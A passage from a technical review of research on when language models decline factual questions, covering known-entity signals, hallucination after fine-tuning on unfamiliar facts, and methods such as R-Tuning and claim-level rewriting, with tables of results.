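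If chat training did make that connection, later fine-tuning could alter it, since it can change the same weights. This is an inference that none of these studies tested by fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts.

Some evidence suggests that further training can change the signal itself. Brzezinka compared two PLLuM models with the original models, which PLLuM's developers had pretrained further on Polish text. The correlation between an entity's familiarity score and its popularity on Polish Wikipedia rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in the larger model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the smaller one. However, continued pretraining differs from fine-tuning on questions and answers, and Brzezinka trained a new probe for each model. PLLuM-12B also never declined to answer in these tests, so the comparison cannot show whether further training changes the link between familiarity and abstention.

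## Recognising a name is not knowing the answer

The entity latents in Gemma 2 respond to the name alone, so they can indicate at most that the model has learned something about the entity, which may not include the fact in question. The hypothesis about fine-tuning depends on this distinction.

### Four kinds of question

A signal that measured only recognition would be a good guide to some questions and a bad guide to others.

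| Entity and attribute | Example question | Recognition signal | What a well-informed model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous entity, known attribute | Where was Barack Obama born? | High | Answer |
| Famous entity, obscure attribute | Who was the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin? | High | Decline, unless it can recall the name |
| Obscure entity, attribute suggested by the name | What is the nationality of a little-known person with a Polish name? | Low | Decline, or offer a guess and call it one |
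| Invented entity | Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems? | Low | Decline |

A model that answered whenever the signal was high would handle Obama and Dalete Systems correctly. But it would wrongly answer a question about Menuhin's father if it recognised Menuhin but had never learned who his father was. When Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked chat models this question in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, one answer was "Salomon Menuhin", which is not the name of any publicly known person.

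A low signal for the little-known Pole would correctly mark the person as unfamiliar, but the model could still give the right answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) leaves citizenship out of its dataset because models can often guess it from superficial patterns. Ferrando and colleagues concede that such guesses may have led them to label some unfamiliar entities as known. Guesses can also be wrong. In Lu and colleagues' study, a model answered Nike when asked which company developed the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting.

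Invented entities do not reliably make a model decline either. Lu and colleagues asked four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about made-up subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations, such as a company's CEO or a landmark's country. They then used real entities to measure how simple each relation was inside the model. For each relation they fitted one linear map from the vector for the subject, s, to the vector for the answer, o:

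ô = Ws + b

Lu and colleagues scored each relation by how much closer ô was to o in direction than s had been. The better the map fitted, the more often the models invented an answer about a made-up subject, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. They suggest that when one map works for most subjects, a model can easily produce a plausible country or constellation for an unfamiliar one. The evidence is only correlational, and the instruction to answer in one short phrase may have made the models less likely to decline. But every subject was unfamiliar by design, so unfamiliarity alone cannot determine whether these models decline.

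The signal may also reflect how a name looks as well as whether the model recognises it. Brzezinka found that classifiers given only the text of a name could tell real entities from invented ones with an AUROC of up to 0.786. Galeone and colleagues list an even simpler cue, the length of the vector for the name's token before the first layer processes it, which tends to be smaller for unknown entities. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tried to separate the two influences by including real entities that the model did not know. A measure of how the model's activations were spread distinguished known entities from these with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, so familiarity mattered a lot. The same measure distinguished unknown real entities from invented ones with an AUROC of only 0.70 to 0.82.

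### How often familiarity and knowledge come apart

Labelling whole entities as known or unknown, as Ferrando and colleagues did, hides much of the gap between recognising a name and knowing a particular fact about it. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) labelled each fact separately for Gemma 2 2B. Of 3,669 entities, 1,865, or about half, had at least one known and at least one forgotten attribute. Such entities are clearly common, but the proportion is rough because the labels are loose. A fact counted as known if more of the answer's tokens ranked among the model's top 500 candidates than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and a token ranked 400th would hardly ever appear in an answer.

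Newer models recognise more names but still make mistakes about them. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to know between 93% and 99% of a set of public figures. For the people they recognised, they agreed with Wikidata on occupation 91% to 93% of the time and on country of residence 87% to 88%. Some of the disagreements may be errors in Wikidata. Claude also claimed to know 5% of the synthetic names, GPT 15% and Gemini 20%. When a name was a near miss for a famous one, the models took it for the famous person in 66% to 95% of cases, which is sensible if the user mistyped but wrong if the name belongs to someone else. These figures describe what the models claimed, not their internal activity.

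A model may have stored a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguished facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. For the fact to count as known, the model also had to answer four questions about it correctly most of the time, two in each direction. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but not name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there.

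GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but models like these failed to recall 25% to 33% without a chance to reason first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely than popular ones to be stored, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled. A model asked an obscure question about a famous entity may therefore be able to find the answer with more effort, so declining at once is not always the best response. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Karpathy's papers looks like an example, because the model named a correct paper later in the same reply.

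### Errors that depend on the name

Cheang and colleagues asked whether a model's internal states differ between errors about familiar and unfamiliar people. They had the base versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 statements about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, then sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the person's name.

To measure this dependence, they blocked attention from the position that produces the answer to the tokens of the name. If P is the model's original distribution over possible next tokens and Q the distribution after blocking, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

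JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The measure is zero if blocking the name makes no difference and grows as the distributions move apart. The researchers used the average for correct answers as the cut-off. They called wrong answers above it associated hallucinations and the rest unassociated. If a model says that Obama was born in Chicago, the error is probably associated, because his name and the city's often appear together. If it says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it has probably just named a likely city. The cut-off is high, since some correct answers must fall below the average too, so an "unassociated" answer may still depend partly on the name.

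The results for LLaMA show how similar associated errors are to correct answers:

| | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Share of answers about the least popular people | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers about the most popular people | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| Cosine similarity within the group at layer 25 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 | about 0.5 |
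| AUROC of a probe separating the errors from correct answers | – | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The cosine similarities compare the vectors at the last token before the answer. In early layers, the similarity is about 0.9 in all three groups, as expected when the prompts share a template. Later layers bring in information about the person, which makes the vectors less similar for correct answers and associated errors, while the vectors for unassociated errors stay more similar. The model also spreads its probability over more possible answers when it makes an unassociated error.

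Some of this follows from the method, since the researchers sorted the errors by attention to the name. But they also disturbed the vectors at the name, which they had not used for sorting, and this also affected associated errors and correct answers similarly. They conclude that the internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. The probe's score of 0.69 is still better than chance, so the states contain a little information about truth. A person's popularity on Wikipedia separated correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, but from associated errors with only 0.48, which is about chance.

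Associated errors correspond only roughly to obscure questions about famous people. Even among the most popular people, unassociated errors outnumbered associated ones by more than two to one. A model can recognise someone and still produce an answer that has little to do with who the person is.

### Training a model to decline

Cheang and colleagues then tested whether a model can learn to decline both kinds of question. They call the method refusal tuning, although it trains the model to abstain. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA on 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and 1,000 it had answered correctly. They replaced the answers to the first set with stock phrases for declining and left the others unchanged. For another copy, they used questions that had produced associated errors instead. Each test set contained 200 new questions.

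The copy trained on unassociated errors declined 82% of the questions that had produced such errors. It declined only 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors, which is no higher than the 29.5% it declined among questions the original model had answered correctly.

Training on associated errors did not solve the problem. That copy declined only 33% of new questions of the kind it had trained on, and 23.5% of those that had produced unassociated errors. The researchers attribute this to associated errors being as varied as the people they concern, whereas unassociated errors share a recognisable internal pattern. The experiment used one light round of fine-tuning with four types of fact, so a larger or more varied training set might do better.

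The experiment started from a base model, so it doesn't show how a chat model loses its tendency to abstain, but it does suggest why abstention might depend on familiarity. If developers teach a model to decline mostly with questions about obscure subjects, the easiest pattern for it to learn may be to decline when it recalls nothing about the subject. It would then answer obscure questions about famous people, as Haiku did with Karpathy.

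### Confidence in wrong answers

Familiarity with the name does not explain every confident error. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six chat models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, and it averaged 0.765 on wrong answers. For ChatGPT, roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer, and 20% to 40% named something that appeared more often alongside the subject in Wikipedia. For example, a model might name a film's producer when asked for its director.

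For films and songs, confidence in wrong answers rose with how often the answer and the subject appeared together, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.66 after controlling for the popularity of each. Confidence correlated much less with the subject's popularity (−0.01 to 0.17 across all three datasets). Confidence in a wrong answer therefore seems to come more from a link between the name and that answer than from recognising the name. This is compatible with Haiku's separate pathways for whether to answer and what to say.

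*HACK* (2025) describes another kind of confident error, in which a model gives a wrong answer with high certainty even though other tests show that it has the right one. Checking for low confidence or an unfamiliar name would not catch these errors.

### Signals that appear after the question

A model could in principle do better by waiting until it has read the whole question. Ferrando and colleagues looked for latents that do this in Gemma 2B, an older chat model, and in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They kept only questions that the model had answered, rightly or wrongly, and recorded its activations at a token just before the reply. They scored each latent by the difference between its average activation on correct and on wrong answers, relative to the variation within each group:

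t = (mean for correct − mean for wrong) / √(variance for correct / number correct + variance for wrong / number wrong)

As with the entity latents, Ferrando and colleagues looked for a latent that worked on every type of entity. They left out basketball players for Gemma 2B because the model declined almost every question about them. The best latent in that model was also active on news reports about undisclosed information, such as one about a fire whose cause investigators had not yet established. They describe latents of this kind as representing uncertainty.

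On new questions, this latent separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732, which means that if we pair each wrong answer with each correct one, the wrong answer has the higher activation in about 73% of pairs. For example, suppose the latent's activation is 9, 6 and 2 on three wrong answers and 5 and 1 on two correct ones. The wrong answer has the higher activation in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The AUROC is not the percentage of the model's answers that are right, and it does not determine how high the activation must be before the model should decline.

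This latent can take account of the attribute a question asks about, which the model has not yet read when the entity latents activate. It also picks out errors among the questions the model chose to answer instead of declining. However, Ferrando and colleagues report only that the latent predicts errors. They do not report a steering result, as they do for the entity latents, showing that it influences whether the model declines.

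Probes give stronger results. Tamoyan and colleagues trained one on the last token of statements containing both an entity and a relation, and it separated known from forgotten facts with an AUROC of about 0.90 in both Gemma 2 models. Part of that score may come from recognising entities, since a model will have forgotten more facts about obscure ones. When they put other facts about the same entity before the statement, the score fell to 0.77 in the 2B model.

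In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) used trivia questions to train probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether the models would correctly answer other sets of factual questions. Where models replied "I don't know", those replies correlated strongly with the probe's score. Success may be harder to predict for models that reason at length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 for a linear probe and 0.76 for a nonlinear one on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at its high reasoning setting.

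### The need for a baseline

None of these errors required fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts. Suppose that a researcher fine-tunes a chat model on such facts and finds that it answers wrongly on 30% of the questions for which the known-entity signal is high. The original model might have had the same error rate. To show that fine-tuning had miscalibrated the signal, the researcher would have to compare the two models at the same signal level:

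c(s) = share of questions with signal level s that the model can answer correctly

The claim is that c(s) is lower after fine-tuning, at least for high values of s. Testing it requires fresh labels for both models, because fine-tuning teaches some facts and can make the model forget others. It also requires several questions about each entity, including obscure questions about famous ones. Discarding entities that the model knows only some facts about would remove many of the questions on which familiarity is most misleading.

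Even a fall in c(s) could have two causes. The signal might have risen for entities the model has learned little about, or stayed the same while the model lost facts about familiar ones. Telling these apart would require measuring the signal on the same questions before and after fine-tuning.

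## What fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts does to a model's answers

Without such measurements of the signal, the evidence comes from models' answers. Several groups have trained models on unfamiliar facts and recorded how the answers changed. They mostly used base models, which haven't been trained to abstain and so can't show whether fine-tuning removes that behavior.

### The conjecture in 2023

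The idea that such training encourages a model to make things up is older than the interpretability findings. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed hallucination in a 2023 talk on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it answers to copy. The Decoder reported that he attributed one type of hallucination to models completing a pattern without expressing their uncertainty. In April 2023, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg wrote a note on why models like ChatGPT need reinforcement learning as well as human-written answers to imitate. Gekhman and colleagues cite Schulman, Goldberg (2023) and a 2021 forum post by Leo Gao for the conjecture that fine-tuning on new facts encourages hallucination.

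Whoever writes a target answer usually can't tell what the model knows. They may train it to guess by giving a specific answer it doesn't know, or train it to withhold an answer it has by writing "I don't know."

### Accuracy falls as the model learns the new facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested the conjecture in a controlled experiment in 2024. They built training sets of equal size from EntityQuestions, varied the share of Unknown facts, and fine-tuned the base version of PaLM 2 on each set. The test questions covered the same 12 relations as the training questions but different facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

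They trained the model for up to 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which time it answered every training question correctly. They also recorded its accuracy when it did best on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 epochs. Ending training at that point is called early stopping.

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones. At early stopping it had learned most of the Known examples and only a small share of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference to test accuracy. The damage came later, as the model learned them. The researchers also trained on one category of fact at a time:

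| Training facts | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

The accuracies for all questions look low partly because more than a third of the dataset is Unknown to the model. The last column shows more clearly how much the model forgot. After 50 epochs on Unknown facts, it failed 44% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly under every prompt.

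To describe how the damage grows, the researchers fitted a linear equation to results from all the training mixtures:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half the training set is Unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. It fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. The match is partly luck, because the model was also learning its last few Known examples during that time, but the equation accounts for 86% of the variation across runs.

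The harm also spread to seven relations absent from the training data, though the coefficient for Unknown examples was smaller there, at −3.0. Learning where unfamiliar places are could therefore make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of giving answers its knowledge does not support.

That reading would fit the hypothesis, but a fall in accuracy alone can't show that it's correct. Accuracy would also fall if the new facts had interfered with old ones, which is how Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect after reproducing it. The experiment measured accuracy on other facts, not whether the model declined to answer, which this base model had never learned to do. The researchers also tested only one model, because just classifying the facts required running it more than 15 million times.

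### Overconfidence about people never seen in training

Some of the tendency to guess arises before fine-tuning. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had six randomly assigned attributes, such as birthplace, university and employer. The main model had 44 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual words.

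Because the researchers generated the data, they knew how a model should respond to a name it has never seen. It should spread its probability over the possible attribute values in proportion to how common they are. Its average loss, the penalty that training minimises, would then equal the entropy of the attribute:

H = −Σ p log p

Suppose people come equally often from four cities. A model that gives each city a probability of 0.25 for a new person has an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, which is the entropy of the distribution. A model that gives one city 0.91 and the others 0.03 each will occasionally be right, but its average loss is about 2.65. A loss above the entropy is thus a sign of unwarranted confidence.

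Early in training, the models matched this baseline. Once they began to learn facts about individuals, their loss on people they had never seen rose above it. As they learned the right birthplaces and employers for people in the data, they also became confident in wrong ones for unseen people. They were still less confident about unseen people, so their outputs partly indicated who was familiar.

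Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the models lost much of what they had learned about the original people, while learning very little about the new ones. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people didn't cause this loss. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced the eventual loss but didn't prevent the initial drop.

This drop was fast, whereas in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment Unknown facts did little harm until the model learned them. The two experiments differ in model size, range of pretraining data and how they measured knowledge, and neither shows which pattern a large chat model would follow. Zucchet and colleagues' models also could not decline to answer. Their result suggests that learning facts at all gives a model a tendency to guess about unfamiliar people, which chat training has to counteract.

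### Unfamiliar questions receive the kind of answer that training gave them

In Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, the question was what a model falls back on when it lacks the knowledge to answer. They reason that a model can easily learn the answers to familiar training questions, because pretraining has already linked the two. It has no such link for an unfamiliar question, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. They call the best answer that ignores the question a "blind guess":

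P_unf = the single distribution P over answers that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

Here sᵢ is the target answer for example i and L is the loss. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the target answers among the unfamiliar examples. If half of those answers are B and half are C, giving each a probability of 0.5 yields a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, whereas spreading the probability evenly over A, B, C and D yields 1.39. The prediction is that the model will use this same distribution when it is asked a new unfamiliar question.

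The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a base model from Meta, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained one model on data where the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, and another on data where those answers were all B or C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread and the second's approached half B and half C.

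Their experiment on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, is more relevant to abstention. They asked the base model each question 12 times and called the question unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. This is a looser standard than the Unknown category in SLiCK, since the model might know the answer and give it five times out of 12. They then trained three models:

| Model | Familiar training questions | Unfamiliar training questions | Replies to unfamiliar test questions |
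|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct answer | Correct answer | Mostly wrong answers |
| 2 | Correct answer | "I don't know" | Mostly "I don't know" |
| 3 | Mixture of correct answers and "I don't know" | The same mixture | The same mixture as for familiar questions |

The third model, the important control, was trained on as many "I don't know" answers as the second, but these were unrelated to what it knew. It declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often. So for a model to learn to decline selectively, the "I don't know" answers had to be paired with questions it could not answer.

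This is the behavioural result closest to the hypothesis. To decline the right questions in the test, the second model must have had internal information about which questions were familiar, and fine-tuning must have determined how it used that information to reply. The first model started from the same weights, so it presumably had much of the same information, but training had taught it to give a specific answer whether or not a question was familiar. If a chat model declines because of a similar learned link between unfamiliarity and declining, training it to answer unfamiliar questions could replace that link.

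Kang and colleagues show that training controls how a model replies to an unfamiliar question, but they did not look inside the models. They also classified whole questions instead of names, so their design does not separate a question about an invented company from one about a famous violinist whose father the model has never heard of. The hypothesis is the narrower claim that, after training on unfamiliar facts, recognising the name becomes enough to stop the model from declining.

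A further experiment comes nearer to a loss of abstention. Here the researchers used reinforcement learning, starting from models they had already trained to decline some of the time: half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3. Declining cost either 3 points or nothing. On a four-way question that the model knows nothing about, a random guess earns on average

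¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75

When declining lost 3 points, guessing was the better choice, and the models guessed more as questions became less familiar. When declining lost nothing, guessing was the worse choice, and they declined more on less familiar questions. Training can therefore push a model that has learned to say "I don't know" back towards guessing, although the starting model had learned to decline at a fixed rate rather than to recognise gaps in its knowledge.

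Early stopping may not prevent blind guessing. When Gekhman and colleagues trained their model to answer Unknown questions with "I don't know", it was already declining 41% of test questions at early stopping. When they trained it on the original answers, it had learned few of the Unknown facts by that point. A model may therefore learn how to respond to unfamiliar questions long before it learns the facts, in which case early stopping could preserve accuracy and still make the model less likely to decline. This is an inference from two separate results, and testing it would require a chat model that already declines questions before fine-tuning.

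### Relabelling the unfamiliar examples

If the answers attached to unfamiliar questions determine how a model handles new ones, changing them should reduce the harm. Gekhman and colleagues did reduce it by replacing those answers with "I don't know". The model's accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8% both at early stopping and after 50 epochs, so the usual decline disappeared. But at early stopping it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right (0.587 × 61.8), compared with 43% for the model trained on ordinary answers. The difference roughly measures how many correct answers the model trained with "I don't know" labels lost by declining to answer.

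An earlier method kept the answers in the training data and added a statement of confidence to each. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a base model each training question once. If its answer matched the correct one, they added "I am sure" to the training example, and otherwise "I am unsure". They then fine-tuned models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on these examples. At test time, each model produced an answer followed by one of the two statements.

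They measured success by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Suppose a model gives three correct answers and one wrong one, ranked from most to least confident. At each correct answer, we take the share of answers so far that are correct, then average these shares. If the wrong answer comes third, the shares are 1, 1 and ¾, which average 0.92. If it comes first, they are ½, ⅔ and ¾, which average 0.64.

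For the largest model, R-Tuning raised average precision on MMLU from 51.9% to 68.9%. The score rose from 67.4% to 77.4% on subjects absent from training, and from 64.1% to 77.3% on new question types in another dataset, ParaRel. The two smaller models gained little on either dataset, and for the 7-billion-parameter model, R-Tuning scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning on ParaRel's new question types (74.6% against 78.1%). Average precision depends only on the ranking, so a model can score well even if it labels most of its correct answers as unsure.

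A later comparison suggests that this happens often. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tested a version of R-Tuning against knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, a method that grades each fact instead of sorting facts into two groups. The researchers, from the South Korean company Naver Cloud and two universities, asked Llama 3.2 3B each training question five times and computed the share of correct answers, k. Each example then received a weight:

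w = (5k + 1) / 6

A fact that the model got right every time had a weight of 1, and one that it never got right had a weight of 1/6. The model still trained on the unfamiliar fact, but that fact changed the model's parameters much less. If the model never got a fact right (k = 0), the researchers also added a special "I don't know" marker after the answer.

They tested the models on general questions from HaluEval, medical questions from MedQA and science questions from SciQ. Ordinary fine-tuning, which never produces the marker, gave 31.0%, 20.4% and 62.7% correct answers. The other two methods gave these results:

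| Test set | Method | Correct answers, marked or not | Correct answers that got the marker | Wrong answers that got the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | R-Tuning | 30.3% | 50.2% | 89.5% |
| HaluEval | Knowledge-weighted | 29.8% | 11.4% | 56.1% |
| MedQA | R-Tuning | 19.7% | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| MedQA | Knowledge-weighted | 18.5% | 21.6% | 51.1% |
| SciQ | R-Tuning | 64.6% | 44.4% | 73.7% |
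| SciQ | Knowledge-weighted | 62.6% | 3.7% | 22.2% |

Both methods seem to lose little accuracy only because an answer followed by the marker still counts as an answer. If users ignored every marked answer, R-Tuning's accuracy on MedQA would fall from 19.7% to about 5%, and the knowledge-weighted model's from 18.5% to 14.5%. Training the model to produce the marker in place of the answer, which is closer to real abstention, reduced accuracy on MedQA to 7.5%.

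The graded weighting itself reduced needless markers. With equal weights, the model marked 22.3% of its correct answers on HaluEval, about twice as many as with graded weights. As a tradeoff, the model with graded weights left 44% of its wrong answers unmarked on HaluEval and 78% on SciQ.

The weighted model was much less selective on unfamiliar datasets. On NEC, which mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones about invented concepts, it marked its answers to 67% of the unanswerable questions and 50% of the answerable ones. R-Tuning marked 100% and 94%. On SelfAware, which also mixes the two types, the weighted model marked the answerable questions more often, at 42% compared with 16% of the unanswerable ones. The answerable questions in these tests may still have been hard for a model of this size, so "I don't know" would sometimes have been appropriate. But the model learned to use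 the marker from gaps in its factual knowledge, and this evidently does not transfer to every unanswerable question.

### Removing claims the model does not know

Relabelling works for short answers but is harder to apply to a biography or an explanation, where one reply may mix familiar and unfamiliar facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) therefore edited ordinary chat examples claim by claim. They used 3,468 prompts and human-written replies from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, to train Qwen3-4B-Base.

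In the main method, Recall Rewrite, a stronger model splits each reply into claims and writes five questions about each factual one. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The stronger model then removes the unknown claims and rewrites the reply. If too little remains to answer the prompt, it writes a reply declining to answer. The process kept about 79% of the factual claims.

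The researchers tested the resulting models on 500 varied entities from WildHalu and on biographies of 500 people:

| Test | Training replies | Declined | Claims supported by evidence | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildHalu | Original | 2 | 76.6% | 8,059 |
| WildHalu | Recall Rewrite | 55 | 84.2% | 6,157 |
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 36.0% | 5,061 |
| Biographies | Recall Rewrite | 252 | 56.2% | 2,561 |

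The model trained on edited replies declined to write half the biographies and produced about half as many correct claims. The supported share covers only the biographies it wrote, so some of the improvement in that share comes from skipping the most obscure people.

These results do not show whether the model declined more because it had seen fewer unfamiliar claims or because it had seen more examples of declining. In another experiment that helps separate the two explanations, Becker and colleagues trained three models on the same prompts, with 302 replies that declined and 1,777 that answered. They varied only whether the factual claims in the answers were known to the base model.

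| Known claims among the factual claims in training | Declined on WildHalu | Declined biographies | Supported claims in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 45 | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of examples of declining, yet the first declined to write 214 biographies and the last only four. Unfamiliar claims in the other training replies apparently kept the model from learning when to decline. Kang and colleagues' account predicts this, because missing knowledge usually went with declining in the first model's training data but often went with a confident answer in the other two. An even mix of known and unknown claims was enough to remove nearly all the declining on biographies.

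The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The training replies averaged 16.5 claims in the first condition and 12.6 in the last, because unknown claims were rarer. The experiment also covers only one base model and one dataset. The base model did not already decline to answer questions, so the experiment shows that unfamiliar claims can prevent abstention from developing, but it doesn't show that they can remove it from a finished chat model. Shen and colleagues' experiments on chat models address more directly whether fine-tuning removes abstention.

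Removing unfamiliar claims did not by itself teach the model to decline. Becker and colleagues also tested an older method that deletes claims with a low probability under the base model, without turning any replies into refusals. It raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 45.1%, but the model declined only three of the 500 requests. The two methods identify unknown claims differently, so the comparison is only rough. Still, a model seems to need both examples of declining and answers that stay within its knowledge.

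Kang and colleagues reduced made-up claims in long replies without making the model decline to answer. They used reinforcement learning with a second model that scored the truth of each claim, and trained this scorer on text generated by the same base model. The base model tended to make false claims about unfamiliar subjects, so the scorer learned to give such claims low scores. In biographies, 64% of claims were true, compared with 47% after ordinary fine-tuning. In plot summaries, 80% were true, compared with 45%. The model made at least as many true claims as before and fewer false ones, mostly by giving less detail about subjects it did not know.

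Recall Rewrite had greater drawbacks. Becker and colleagues tested it on three sets of questions, each half answerable and half unanswerable. The rates below for answerable questions follow from their reported precision and recall.

| Test | Unanswerable questions declined, original replies | Unanswerable questions declined, Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions declined, original replies | Answerable questions declined, Recall Rewrite |
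|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises (FalseQA) | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts (NEC) | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Real questions with invented nouns inserted (RefuNQ) | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

On each test, the model declined about twice as many answerable questions as before. This was a poor tradeoff for false premises, where it caught only 7 or 8 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions but declined 11 points more of the answerable ones. In the biography test, by contrast, the ordinary model had made things up about nearly all the people this model declined to describe. The model also declined 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, where a missing fact should hardly matter.

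## The hypothesis, premise by premise

The base model that Becker and colleagues trained on unfamiliar claims never learned when to decline a biography. The hypothesis is about a chat model that has already learned to decline, and it proposes a mechanism for the loss. It needs five premises:

1. Chat models decline factual questions by default.
2. A known-entity signal overrides this default.
3. An unfamiliar training example rewards an answer where the default would decline.
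4. Training meets this demand by changing something that many questions share, not by memorising each example.
5. The change carries over to entities that never appeared in the training data.

Direct evidence supports the default, its override and the carry-over to new entities, but it comes from different models. The default and the override are best documented in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the carry-over in two open chat models whose circuits nobody has traced. The premise that an unfamiliar example rewards an answer follows almost directly from how supervised fine-tuning works. The premise that training changes something shared is the weakest, and is inferred from models' answers.

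No published work appears to state the whole argument. The older part is the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows, which Kaplan and colleagues credit to Schulman, among others. Lindsey and colleagues described a circuit in which recognising a name can switch off the model's default of declining to answer, but they did not connect it to later fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues come closest to joining the two ideas, suggesting that training on new facts displaces the internal activity associated with declining and so makes unsupported questions "appear more answerable than they should". Their hypothesis does not include a known-entity signal.

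### Support and objections

In Haiku, the "can't answer" features seem to be active on any question in a chat. Other models vary a good deal, and the amount of training after pretraining seems to matter. Becker and colleagues asked for biographies of 500 people from OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published a version after each stage of chat training. The version with only supervised fine-tuning declined 9 requests. The model declined 200 after preference training and 229 after final reinforcement learning. A chat model at the first of these stages declines so rarely that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts could hardly reduce its abstention.

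Qwen3-4B-Instruct declined 243 of the same requests, although the smaller Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer obscure questions by default. A high rate of declining does not prove that declining is the default, because a model might answer by default and decline when it detects an unfamiliar name. The evidence from Gemma 2 fits this alternative at least as well, since the unknown-entity latent that Ferrando and colleagues found had a much larger effect than the known-entity latent.

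Changing Haiku's known-answer features changed whether it answered, which is causal evidence for the override. The main objection comes from an experiment in which Che and Li swapped familiarity readings between questions. Giving unknown entities the reading of known ones had little effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to one of the models that stopped abstaining in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

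Training on an unfamiliar example rewards answering, because if the target is an address, any probability the model gives to an apology raises its loss. Familiar examples also reward answering, so the hypothesis requires unfamiliar ones to do so more strongly. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a general question-answering dataset not filtered for facts new to the model, and it too became much worse at recognising questions it should decline. But the fine-tuned model got only 31% of HotpotQA test questions right, so many of the training facts were probably unfamiliar anyway, and the result may not mean that unfamiliarity is unnecessary.

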